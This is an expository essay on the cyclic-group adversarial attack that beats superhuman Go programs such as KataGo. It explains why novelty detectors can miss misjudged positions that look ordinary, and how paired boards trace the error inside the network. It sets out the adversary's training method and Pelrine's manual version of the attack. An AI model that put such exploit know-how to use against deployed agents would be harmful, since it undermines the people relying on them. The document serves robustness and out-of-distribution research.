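# When exploited positions look ordinary: vulnerability and being out of distribution in Go programs and other learned agents

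## Rare, unusual-looking and misjudged: three different properties of a position

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero played Go at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself, and later programs have learned the same way. These programs still have odd weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but loses to human amateurs.

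KataGo may go wrong in certain positions because they are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those in its training data. This explanation combines three claims: that such positions were rare in training, that they score as unusual on a measure of novelty, and that the program misjudges them. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

### Groups, liberties and life

A stone stays where its owner put it until the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a *group* (diagonal contact does not count), and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A single stone in the open has four liberties, a stone on the edge three, and a stone in the corner two. Two stones side by side in the open share six. When White fills the last liberty of a black group, White captures the whole group and removes it from the board. If a line of stones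 joins two opposite corners, the safety of a stone in one corner can therefore depend on an empty point in the other.

Eight black stones in a three-by-three square surround an empty point, which players call an *eye*. In the open, this group has thirteen liberties, twelve around the outside and one in the eye. White cannot play in the eye first, because a white stone there would have no liberties and would capture nothing. Once White has filled the twelve outer points, a stone in the eye takes the last liberty and captures all eight black stones.

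A second hole would make Black's group safe. For example, thirteen black stones can form a block three points high and five wide, with two separate empty points, or eyes, inside. Even if White fills the whole outside, a white stone in one eye leaves the other open, so White can never take the last liberty. A group with two eyes is *alive*, meaning that no attack can capture it. A group that cannot make two eyes is usually *dead*, even while its stones are still on the board. Where two neighbouring groups both lack two eyes, the players race to capture each other's group. In simple cases, a group with five liberties beats a group with four, whoever moves first, so a player who miscounts a large group's liberties by one can lose the game.

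A *cyclic group* forms a large ring around other stones. Its liberties may lie both inside and outside the ring, and the ordinary rules of capture apply to it.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. Go programs commonly count the points each player occupies or surrounds. White also receives compensation for moving second, typically seven and a half points, with the half point preventing draws.

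### How KataGo learns, and from which positions

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the network as a stack of layers, most of which combine each point on the board only with its immediate neighbours. A few layers also compute means and maxima over the entire board and feed them back to every point. Two of the network's outputs are the *policy head*, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head*, which gives the chance that the player to move will win.

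The search builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position it needs three numbers for every move $c$: the network's mean prediction $q_c$ over the positions examined beyond that move, the policy head's probability $p_c$, and a count $n_c$ of how often the search has already gone that way. With $n$ for the total of these counts over all moves, the search follows the move that has the largest value of

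$$q_c + 1.1\,p_c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_c}.$$

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely explored, and it shrinks as $n_c$ grows. The number of positions the program examines before a move is its number of *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits are already enough to make a later version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

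Search can correct a wrong first estimate if the estimates a few moves deeper are right. Search helps much less when the network makes the same error throughout the tree, because $q_c$ averages the network's own predictions.

In *self-play* the current network takes both sides. Afterwards training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L = 1.5\,\ln\frac{1}{w} \;+\; \sum_m \pi_m \ln\frac{1}{\hat\pi_m} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

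$w$ is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result of the game. $\pi_m$ is the share of search effort that went to move $m$, apart from some pruning, and $\hat\pi_m$ is the policy head's prediction of that share. The last term, with a small constant $\lambda$, keeps the weights small. Wu adds further terms, such as one for the final score. The main 2019 run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, about 57 per game. Later networks have had far more training.

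These positions are mostly the ones that arise when two copies of the network both try to win. Wu also mixed in deliberate disorder, so that the program could analyse human games with mistakes in them:

- The opening moves of each game come straight from the policy head at random, about 14 moves on average on the full-sized board.
- One game in twenty starts with a handicap, and another one in twenty takes an odd turn early on, when the program draws three to ten random moves and plays the best of them.
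- In 2.5% of positions the program branches off to try an alternative move.

Positions are also less likely to enter the training data after one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns. The probability of including them falls to as low as a tenth in a hopeless game.

Nearly all of these detours last only an odd move or two, after which both copies go back to playing as well as they can. The detours therefore add few examples of a formation that takes dozens of moves to build and that a competent opponent would break up on the way. This is an inference from the training recipe, and confirming it would require counting positions. The training data also changes over time because it comes from a window of recent positions, about 22 million by the end of the main run, so positions that were common early on can disappear entirely.

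### Novelty needs a description

Wang and colleagues cite a figure of about $10^{172}$ possible Go positions, while KataGo's main training run contained $2.4\times10^{8}$. Openings repeat, but by the middle game almost every board is new. Defining "out of distribution" as "absent from training as an exact board" would therefore include nearly every middle-game position, even those KataGo plays superbly, so it would not explain why KataGo misplays others.

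Any useful judgement of novelty therefore works on a description $f(s)$ of the position $s$, which keeps some properties of the board and drops the rest. Under a training distribution $D$, the probability of the description is

$$p_f(s) = \Pr_{s'\sim D}\left[f(s') = f(s)\right].$$

Almost no position is unusual if $f$ is the move number, but almost every position is if $f$ is the exact board. *Surface statistics* fall between these extremes. They are quantities that one can compute from small areas of the board or from simple totals, such as the number of stones of each colour, the move number, or how often each three-by-three pattern of black, white and empty points occurs (there are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ such patterns away from the edge). Whether a group closes into a ring is not a surface statistic, because one has to follow the stones all the way round to find out, so a board can have common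 surface statistics and a rare large-scale structure.

A long list of pattern counts brings the old problem back, since two boards seldom agree on every count. One then has to look for close matches instead of equal ones, and choose how to measure closeness. Even with the features fixed, the answer can depend on the units. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a probability density $p(x)$ changes when one stretches or squeezes the coordinates, but the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, which compares two distributions at the same point, does not. The ratio requires a definite second distribution, which in Go could come from an adversary's games once somebody has found the adversary.

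### The three properties

A position is *rare* when $p_f(s)$ is small for a stated $f$ or, with a rich description, when few training positions lie near it. Rarity is a fact about the training data, and anyone with the data can check it.

A position is *novel according to a measure* when its score $N(s)$ exceeds a threshold that familiar positions seldom exceed. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a common procedure, which is to score every item in a reference set of size $n$, sort the scores, and put the threshold at place $n(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one reference position in twenty counts as novel by construction. Whether a position counts as novel therefore depends on the measure, the reference set and $\alpha$ as well as on the position.

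A position is *misjudged* when the error

$$\lvert v(s) - v^*(s)\rvert$$

is large, where $v(s)$ is the program's estimate of the chance of winning and $v^*(s)$ is the result under perfect play from there on: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss. Nobody can compute $v^*$ for most boards. In some it is plain enough, for example when one player can capture a huge group on the next move and the game turns on it. Moderate errors are harmless. On the empty board $v$ is close to 0.5 while $v^*$ must be 0 or 1, and an even estimate is the sensible one for two equal, imperfect players. The errors that matter are close to 1, where the program is all but certain of a win in a position that it has lost.

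A position has the third property only if an opponent can reach it by legal play and the victim then makes a losing error there. Such a position is an *exploited state*. Wang and colleagues let their adversary place stones and pass like any other player, and also query the victim's network, which stays fixed. They contrast this with an attack by Lan and colleagues (2022), who made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two moves to the board. The altered history implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move, which a real opponent cannot force.

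### Why training tolerates a large error

Training lowers an average. Suppose a class of positions has frequency 0.001 in the training data and an error of 1 every time, while the error on all other positions averages 0.2. The overall mean is

$$0.999 \times 0.2 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.2008 .$$

This class of positions adds 0.001 to the average error, so eliminating the error on it would lower the average about as much as reducing the error on ordinary positions from 0.2 to 0.199.

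KataGo's actual loss is logarithmic and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but rare mistakes still add little to the average. If the value head gives the eventual winner a 1% chance, the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, compared with about 0.69 for an even guess. At a frequency of 0.001, such mistakes add about 0.0046 to the average loss, before the factor of 1.5 is applied.

A kind of position can be rare and still appear many times in training. One position in a thousand would have meant 241,000 training positions in the main run, while one in a million would have meant 241, perhaps from as few as four or five games.

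Self-play can keep the error out of even this average. The value head learns to predict who won the game, and the same network plays both sides. If both sides overlook a capture, the side that should lose may win, and the recorded result then agrees with the wrong estimate. The loss is then almost zero, however large $\lvert v - v^*\rvert$ is. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect self-play to find and remove the exploits that are easy to discover, so the remaining ones would be those that two copies of the same network rarely come across or rarely punish.

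An opponent changes how much each class of position counts in the average error. If it can steer every game into the bad class, the frequency of that class at the decisive moment is 1 instead of 0.001, and the mean error there is 1, even though the network is unchanged. This is the gap between average-case and worst-case performance, and a low training loss is evidence only about the average case.

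### What the novelty measures respond to

Most measures of novelty come from work on image classifiers. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) sorts common scores into those based on the confidence of a model's output and those based on the distance of its internal features from familiar ones. It notes that the distance scores depend on the choice of features. Here $h(s)$ denotes such features, given as a list of the $d$ activations of some layer. In every formula below, a larger score means more novel.

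**Likelihood.** Fit a density model $p$ to the training data and take

$$N(s) = -\log p(h(s)),$$

or apply $p$ to the raw input. The score responds to how little density the model assigns at that point. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that raw likelihood can rank inputs wrongly because of its sensitivity to low-level statistics. There is a geometric difficulty as well, which Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, set out. Samples from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. With $d=100$, ordinary samples sit about ten units away from the most "likely" point of all.

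One repair scores the departure from that distance, $\bigl|\lVert z\rVert - \sqrt d\,\bigr|$, where $z$ is the input in the model's Gaussian coordinates. Osada and colleagues show how this fails with a five-dimensional example. Adapted to $d=100$, their example is the vector $(10, 0, \dots, 0)$. Its first coordinate is ten standard deviations out, which practically never happens, yet its length is exactly $\sqrt d = 10$, so the score is zero. Because the score depends only on length, it can miss a highly abnormal arrangement of coordinates.

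**Mahalanobis distance.** With a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, both estimated from training features,

$$N(s) = \min_c\,(h(s)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(s)-\mu_c).$$

It responds to how far the features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many networks it largely tracks the length of the feature vector. Images with long feature vectors scored as novel and images with short ones as familiar, whether or not they came from the training distribution. Some plain single-colour images therefore passed as familiar. Scaling all feature vectors to unit length first improved detection across 44 image models. (A Go network has no image classes, so one would fit a single mean, or separate means for, say, won and lost positions.)

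**Nearest-neighbour distance.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales features to unit length, $z = h(s)/\lVert h(s)\rVert$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$:

$$N(s) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

It responds to how isolated the features are, and it needs no Gaussian assumption.

**Ensemble disagreement.** Train $M$ networks from different random starting weights, let $\bar v$ be their mean estimate, and compute

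$$N(s) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(v_m(s)-\bar v(s)\bigr)^2 .$$

Ensemble disagreement measures how differently the networks extrapolate from the same data, so it is zero if they all make the same mistake. *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) found that ensembles did poorly at spotting distant points on a two-dimensional toy problem whose data varied in both directions, because the members settled on similar, simple boundaries. When the data lay along a line within the plane, the members' predictions differed at points off the line, so their disagreement helped identify distant points.

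**Prediction error of a random network.** Fix a network $g$ with random weights and $K$ outputs, train a second network $u$ to imitate it on the training data, and measure

$$N(s) = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(u_i(s)-g_i(s)\bigr)^2 .$$

The error in random network distillation reflects how badly the trained network's imitation of the random network carries over from the training inputs to $s$. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks the expected error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. In that idealised setting the two measures are equivalent, though they take different amounts of computation. The formula for the variance contains the training inputs but not the training labels, so the score would be the same if every label were wrong.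 Real networks are finite and learn features as they train, which the limit leaves out, so the result is only a guide to how they behave.

Li and colleagues argue more generally that all these scores measure something other than whether an input comes from the training distribution. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the classifier to learn what separates dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and a score based on distances between features could not separate them reliably. Larger models reduced the problem only slowly. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that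 helped with one unfamiliar dataset hurt on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of new input to expect.

Suppose a Go network's features represented local shapes well but the closing of a ring badly. A ring position would then have nearly the same features as some ordinary position, and the value head, which works from those features, would give it nearly the same value. The poor representation of rings would cause both the low novelty score and the wrong value estimate.

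Low confidence is also a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers were markedly less certain about in-distribution images that contained several objects. The empty Go board is a clearer example. Every game without a handicap starts from it, yet the value head is about as uncertain as it can be about who will win.

### Four combinations

Crossing the verdict of a novelty measure with the quality of the program's judgement gives four kinds of position.

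| | Soundly judged | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar by the measure** | An ordinary middle-game fight with a roughly correct estimate | An ordinary-looking board on which the program is sure of winning and is about to lose a large group |
| **Novel by the measure** | A board of scattered, senseless stones on which one side is plainly far ahead, and the program's estimate agrees | A strange board with a badly wrong estimate |

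If exploited states are vulnerable because they are out of distribution, they belong in the bottom right of the table, where positions look unusual and are misjudged. An alarm triggered by high novelty would catch those, but it would miss misjudged positions that look ordinary (top right) and give false alarms on unusual-looking positions that are judged correctly (bottom left). The table leaves out rarity, which is counted separately because a rare position can get a low novelty score and a fairly common one a high score.

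Finding that exploited positions are novel would not show that novelty is a good sign of error, because the program may judge many other novel positions correctly. Suppose the program misjudges 100 of 100,000 positions, and a measure marks 5,000 as novel, including all 100. The program still judges 98% of the marked positions correctly. Showing that novelty is linked to misjudgement requires comparing the error rate among novel positions with the rate among familiar ones. Attacks alone cannot provide this comparison, because they are designed to find errors.

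A position's row also depends on the description $f$. If we add "some group closes into a large ring" to a list of surface statistics, a board can change from familiar to novel even though the error in $v(s)$ stays the same.

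## The cyclic attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained one program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the *victim*, by any legal means. They had not planned to study rings, and worked out afterwards how the adversary was winning.

### Training against a fixed opponent

KataGo learned from games in which both sides improved together, whereas the adversary trained against a fixed victim. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

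The adversary searches before each move, much as KataGo does, but with a different model of its opponent. A program in self-play can model the other side as moving the way it would itself. When the adversary's search reaches a position with the victim to move, it runs the victim's network on that position and samples a reply from the policy head's probabilities. On its own turns in the search, the adversary uses KataGo's selection formula, but the averages $q_c$ exclude unfinished positions where the victim is to move. The search requires a copy of the victim that can run on any position, but no access to its weights.

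The policy head alone is a crude model of a victim that searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. For the main results, they used the policy head alone and gave the adversary 600 visits per move.

An adversary with random initial weights loses almost every game against a strong player. It can still learn something from those losses, because KataGo's training method includes side tasks such as predicting who will own each point at the end. Wang and colleagues also used a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly strong victims, starting with an early, weak KataGo network playing without search. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, and eventually to the strongest one then available. The victim's network then stayed the same while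 its search increased from 2 visits to 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. For most of this stage, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so Wang and colleagues barred all these victims from passing until their only remaining legal moves were inside their own secure territory. This *guarded* KataGo is about as strong as the original. It won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both had 2,048 visits.

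Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The KataGo network it attacked had taken at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computing. It played under 2% as many games (1.01 million against 56.6 million), but games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of computing. A snapshot from a little over halfway through the training already won 94% of its games against guarded KataGo at 4,096 visits.

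The adversary found another weakness before it settled on rings. An expert on the team reviewed games sampled from successive stages of its training, which ran to 545 million steps. At around 220 million steps, the adversary was beating guarded KataGo without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties. The victim would often fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, then lose both on the next move. Some of the captured groups were rings, but more were not. This attack almost never worked when the victim searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly built rings, and only towards 500 million did it start to win consistently against victims with more search. KataGo's network evidently misjudged more than one kind of large group, and the attacks on rings were the ones that still worked when the victim could look ahead.

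### Win rates

The finished adversary played the strongest KataGo network of the time, with these results:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unmodified | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Guarded | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unmodified | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unmodified | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unmodified | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

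The rows for unmodified KataGo show that the restriction on passing does not explain the attack's success. More search helps the victim, but at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on few games. A 72% win rate over 50 games has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%.

The adversary wins and loses by very large margins. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows eight sample games at 10 million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives away most of the board to set up one capture, and has no other way to win if the capture fails.

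A ring on the board does not guarantee a capture. Wang and colleagues looked at ten games that an earlier version of the adversary lost, and in each it had built a ring or come within one stone of it. In four games it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but did not. In the other six the victim broke through the encirclement, though often with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway to tidy up.

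The adversary is a bad Go player by ordinary standards. *Human games*, another page of the site, records that Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it had a novice's rank of about 17 kyu. It chose its moves assuming that its human opponents would play like KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary transfers poorly even between KataGo networks.

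### One game from the opening to the capture

In the game that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, guarded KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author who plays at the expert rank of 6 dan, wrote the commentary in *Adversarial policies in Go*.

White plays poor, unconventional moves from the start. By move 9 Black's estimate of its winning chances is above 90%, and a strong human in Black's place would also have a large advantage. At move 20 White starts building a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board, which players would normally call dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black takes the rest of the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because a player who is strong in an area can safely leave several moves there unanswered.

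At move 74 White begins using its "dead" stones to surround Black in the top left. This takes more than a hundred moves, and Black's stones there link up into a ring that isn't connected to Black's other groups.

Black's last chance to save the ring comes at move 189. Simple moves would save it and win the game by a huge margin, and Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might find them. Black plays a different move, and after that nothing can save the ring. (The commentary attributes move 189 to White, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram's caption also attributes the choice to Black.) White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

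In games like this, the victim typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Until move 189, Black was winning provided that it defended, so a high estimate agreed with $v^*$, the result under perfect play. Black chose the wrong move at 189, but its high estimate became wrong only once the ring could no longer be saved. Wang and colleagues plot the victim's prediction loss in the games it lost and find it elevated until 40 to 50 moves before the end. But they compare each estimate with the actual result of the game, so early estimates that were right at the time also raise the loss.

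The collapse can be messy. In one randomly selected game against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the victim's estimate went as follows:

| Move | Victim's estimate of its chances |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273. During this stretch the two sides were fighting over a *ko*, a shape in which the players could capture a single stone back and forth forever if the rules did not forbid immediate recapture. The result under perfect play changes only when a player makes a mistake, so either the two programs took turns blundering for 25 moves or some of these estimates were badly wrong.

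### How much search it takes to find the right move

The falling win rates in the first table do not prove that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, because a victim that searches more might build fewer of them. The adversary's model of the victim also becomes less accurate as the victim searches more, because the model leaves out that search.

To get around this, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that a victim with 1,600 visits had lost. Each position was the victim's last chance to win and had fairly clear right and wrong moves. The team then had KataGo search each one again with more visits. An inconclusive move puts off the decision.

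| Visits | Right move | Inconclusive | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Search corrects eight of the ten mistakes, but only with about 300 times the original number of visits.

The positions came from the earlier adversary, which had trained only against victims using 256 visits or fewer. The final adversary sets up captures that take a deeper search to find. In 25 sampled wins by the earlier adversary, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance to prevent it. In 25 wins by the final adversary against a victim using 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. These counts include the quickest route to the capture plus any delaying moves the victim actually played.

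KataGo can miss a nearby capture even with a lot of search. In six of the earlier adversary's games, the capture was only three moves away. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of the six positions. In the sixth, it still chose the wrong move with 1 million visits but found the right one with 2.5 million. This may be because the selection formula gives few visits to a move that the policy head and the value head both underrate.

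Finally, the team took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, again at the last chance to win. Given 1 billion visits on each position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. The cyclic attack is therefore a very clear case of misjudgement. An expert can identify the correct move, but KataGo misses it even with around a hundred times the search that programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

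### The attack by hand, and against other programs

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack himself, with no computer help during play. His method was to place a small group where the program would surround it, surround the program's encircling stones, and make their capture certain before the program defended them. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

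He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits this way. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot based on KataGo and then the strongest on the server. He captured the ring in the fifteenth game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. A human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat anyone.

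Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are separately trained programs that play at a superhuman level with enough search. Wang and colleagues ran the adversary against both without further training, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Pelrine, a human who could adapt, did better against Leela Zero, winning six of nine games when it had 4,096 visits and also beating it at 100,000 visits.

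Other players have since used the attack on these programs and on two more, FineArt and Sai. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, an online discussion among Go players, one member reports using it to beat a KataGo bot that used little search. Later work extended the result to a program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes this program as still vulnerable to the original attack. KataGo networks later trained on ring positions resist the original adversary, but an adversary trained further against them can still beat them.

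The attack works against different programs, so it probably does not depend on an accident in one set of weights. Pelrine also won with it by hand and had to adapt the plan to each game, so it cannot be a memorised sequence of moves.

### How often large rings arise

David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, excluding rings that are safe for some other reason. He suggests in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, that a simple method of judging groups that fails on rings would still work on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. He adds that the ring often survives even where the method ought to fail, so the network has little pressure to learn a better one. He also finds rings too rare in professional play to supply enough training examples.

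A post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, apparently also by Wu, points out that players surround each other's stones all the time, but hardly ever with an unbroken ring. If we described the board only as "one group surrounds another", positions with such a ring would therefore count as common.

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on 56.6 million games. If 0.1% of them contained a ring, that would be 56,600 games. The true number could be far lower, because Wu's figure is an upper limit and self-play may produce rings less often than human play does. A ring is also on the board for only part of a game, so rings appear in a smaller share of positions than of games. Counting the rings in KataGo's publicly archived self-play games would give a firmer answer.

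### Do the positions look ordinary?

The positions in the cyclic attack look ordinary in many respects. Every stone got there by a legal move, a competent player can read out each local fight, and even the move that completes the ring can be a good one. In Pelrine's game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, no small part of the board would have looked strange to a player. Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36, and by move 95 he had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had the ring surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

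The trained adversary's games look less ordinary. It opens badly, plays many stones on the second and third lines, leaves apparently dead stones around the board and falls far behind. A novelty measure based on the number of stones near the edge, or on the size of the lead, might flag such a game by move 50, long before any ring had closed, and would probably flag it even if the ring never closed.

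The lopsided score alone would have made positions like these scarce in KataGo's training data, whatever the shape of the groups. Wu's 2019 training method keeps fewer positions from games that one side has almost certainly lost, and the victim's estimate of the adversary's chance of winning is below 1% for most of the game.

But strange play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs that play oddly. One makes random moves, another makes random moves as near the edge as it can, a third fills the board in a spiral, and a fourth copies the opponent's last move in mirror image. Their games must be very unusual by almost any measure, yet none of the programs did well against guarded KataGo, even when KataGo played without search.

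The adversary trained on boards from 7-by-7 to 19-by-19. Another clue is that it beats KataGo at 8,192 visits only on boards of 12-by-12 or larger, the only sizes on which it builds rings. Pelrine's games also suggest that the adversary's terrible openings are not essential, since he could not neglect the rest of the board as much as the adversary did. But nobody has measured how unusual his games are, and a nine-stone handicap itself makes the board lopsided.

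Wang and colleagues did not score any of these positions with a novelty measure, so it is unknown whether one would flag them. Running one on the adversary's games would not settle the question, because a high score could come from the low stones, the huge lead or the ring, and the games contain all three together. Separating these causes requires pairs of boards that are identical except that only one has the closed ring.

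## Boards that differ by one stone

Wang and colleagues made such pairs while looking for the source of the error inside KataGo's network. They took a board with a closed ring and opened the ring by recolouring one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving one stone to a neighbouring point. They chose edits that did not change which groups live or die, how many liberties each group has, which player leads or which next moves are best. Recolouring suits this purpose because it neither adds nor removes an empty point.

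### Three pairs and a control

| Origin of the board | Edit | Status of the ring | Change in KataGo's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves left | Recolour two stones | Dead | Dramatic, in many versions |
| A human's game against KataGo | Recolour one stone | Dead | Dramatic, in many versions |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | Move one stone by one point | Alive | None reported |
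| Control, from the same game | Change the latest move | Already open on both boards | None reported |

The two hand-built boards have the same score. The scores of the two boards from the human's game differ by at most one point, which does not affect who wins. Wang and colleagues use the word "dramatic" but give no figures. The versions are *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at successive stages of training.

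The third pair should not show a large change, because the ring there is safe and KataGo is winning. A network that overrates the safety of rings would still evaluate the position correctly. The evidence that closing a ring alters KataGo's evaluation therefore comes from the first two pairs.

A pair can expose an error even when nobody knows the correct evaluation. If boards $a$ and $b$ have the same correct value $v^*$, then

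$$\lvert v(a)-v(b)\rvert \;\le\; \lvert v(a)-v^*\rvert + \lvert v(b)-v^*\rvert ,$$

so at least one of the two errors is half the gap or more. If a network gave one board a 95% chance of winning and the other 15%, at least one estimate would be off by 40 percentage points. In the first two pairs we also know which way the error goes. The ring is dead and its owner has lost, so whichever estimate favours the owner is the wrong one. All this depends on the two boards really being equivalent, for which we have an expert's reading of the position and no proof. The hand-built board has few possible moves, which makes it easier to check.

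The score and the stones near the edge are practically the same on both boards of a pair, so they cannot explain why the evaluation changes. Most surface statistics hardly change either. A 19-by-19 board contains 289 three-by-three squares. One point belongs to at most nine of them, and two neighbouring points together belong to at most twelve, so at least 277 of the 289 local patterns, or 96%, are the same on both boards.

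A novelty measure based on stone counts and local patterns would usually give the two boards nearly the same score, so the score would not show which one KataGo misjudges.

### Surrounded, but not by a ring

Opening a ring could instead matter because it lets the stones inside get out. KataGo might have trouble with any group that surrounds another, or with liberties that lie inside a group.

Wu answered a version of this objection in an online discussion of the attack. He drew three diagrams, each with one group surrounding another. In diagram A, the surrounding stones form a closed ring. In B and C, they still enclose the inner group but don't link back to themselves. According to Wu, KataGo consistently misjudges positions like A and has no trouble with positions like B and C.

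A wall can have a gap and still let nothing through, because stones connect only along the lines of the board. A *crosscut* is a two-by-two square with black stones on one diagonal and white stones on the other. Neither the two black stones nor the two white stones are connected along a line. A black ring with a crosscut in it is therefore open, but the white group inside is still cut off from the white stones outside.

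Wu reports that breaking the ring in this way removes the error across many positions from the adversary's games, whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or between it and the inner group. Wu, who develops KataGo, gives no count of positions or any evaluations, but his informal report covers more boards than the two pairs above and agrees with them. He also tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another separately trained program, and found all three misjudge them badly. He does not say whether he opened the rings for those programs too.

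If a description records only whether one group surrounds another, A, B and C all count as familiar. If it also records whether the surrounding group closes into a loop, only A is rare, and A is the board KataGo misjudges.

### Where the two boards diverge inside the network

Each main layer of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 256 *channels*, each a 19-by-19 grid with one number for each point of the board. The team recorded these numbers, called activations, at the input layer, at layers 2 to 41 and at the final layer before the policy and value heads. They used the network without search throughout.

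The first comparison covered nine checkpoints on a single board, the one from the human's game with the ring closed. The checkpoints were the attacked network, four earlier ones and four later ones, at roughly equal intervals of training. The last two had also trained on some ring positions. They differed from the attacked network much more than the other six did, so the difference was larger than the usual drift over a similar amount of training.

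All the checkpoints were very similar up to about layer 11. The newest one then began to differ from the attacked network, and the difference became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. With each channel averaged over the board, the two retrained checkpoints diverged from the rest after layer 21.

The second comparison kept the attacked network fixed and changed the board. On the pair from the human's game, the activations at layer 25 were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly over the entire board, although the boards differed at only one point. The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair and, more faintly, in the pair where the ring is alive. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, even though the edit there changed the most recent move, so not every small edit produces the effect.

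Retraining on ring positions changed these channels too. With the ring closed, switching from the attacked network to the newest checkpoint changed their activations in much the same way as opening the ring did in the attacked network.

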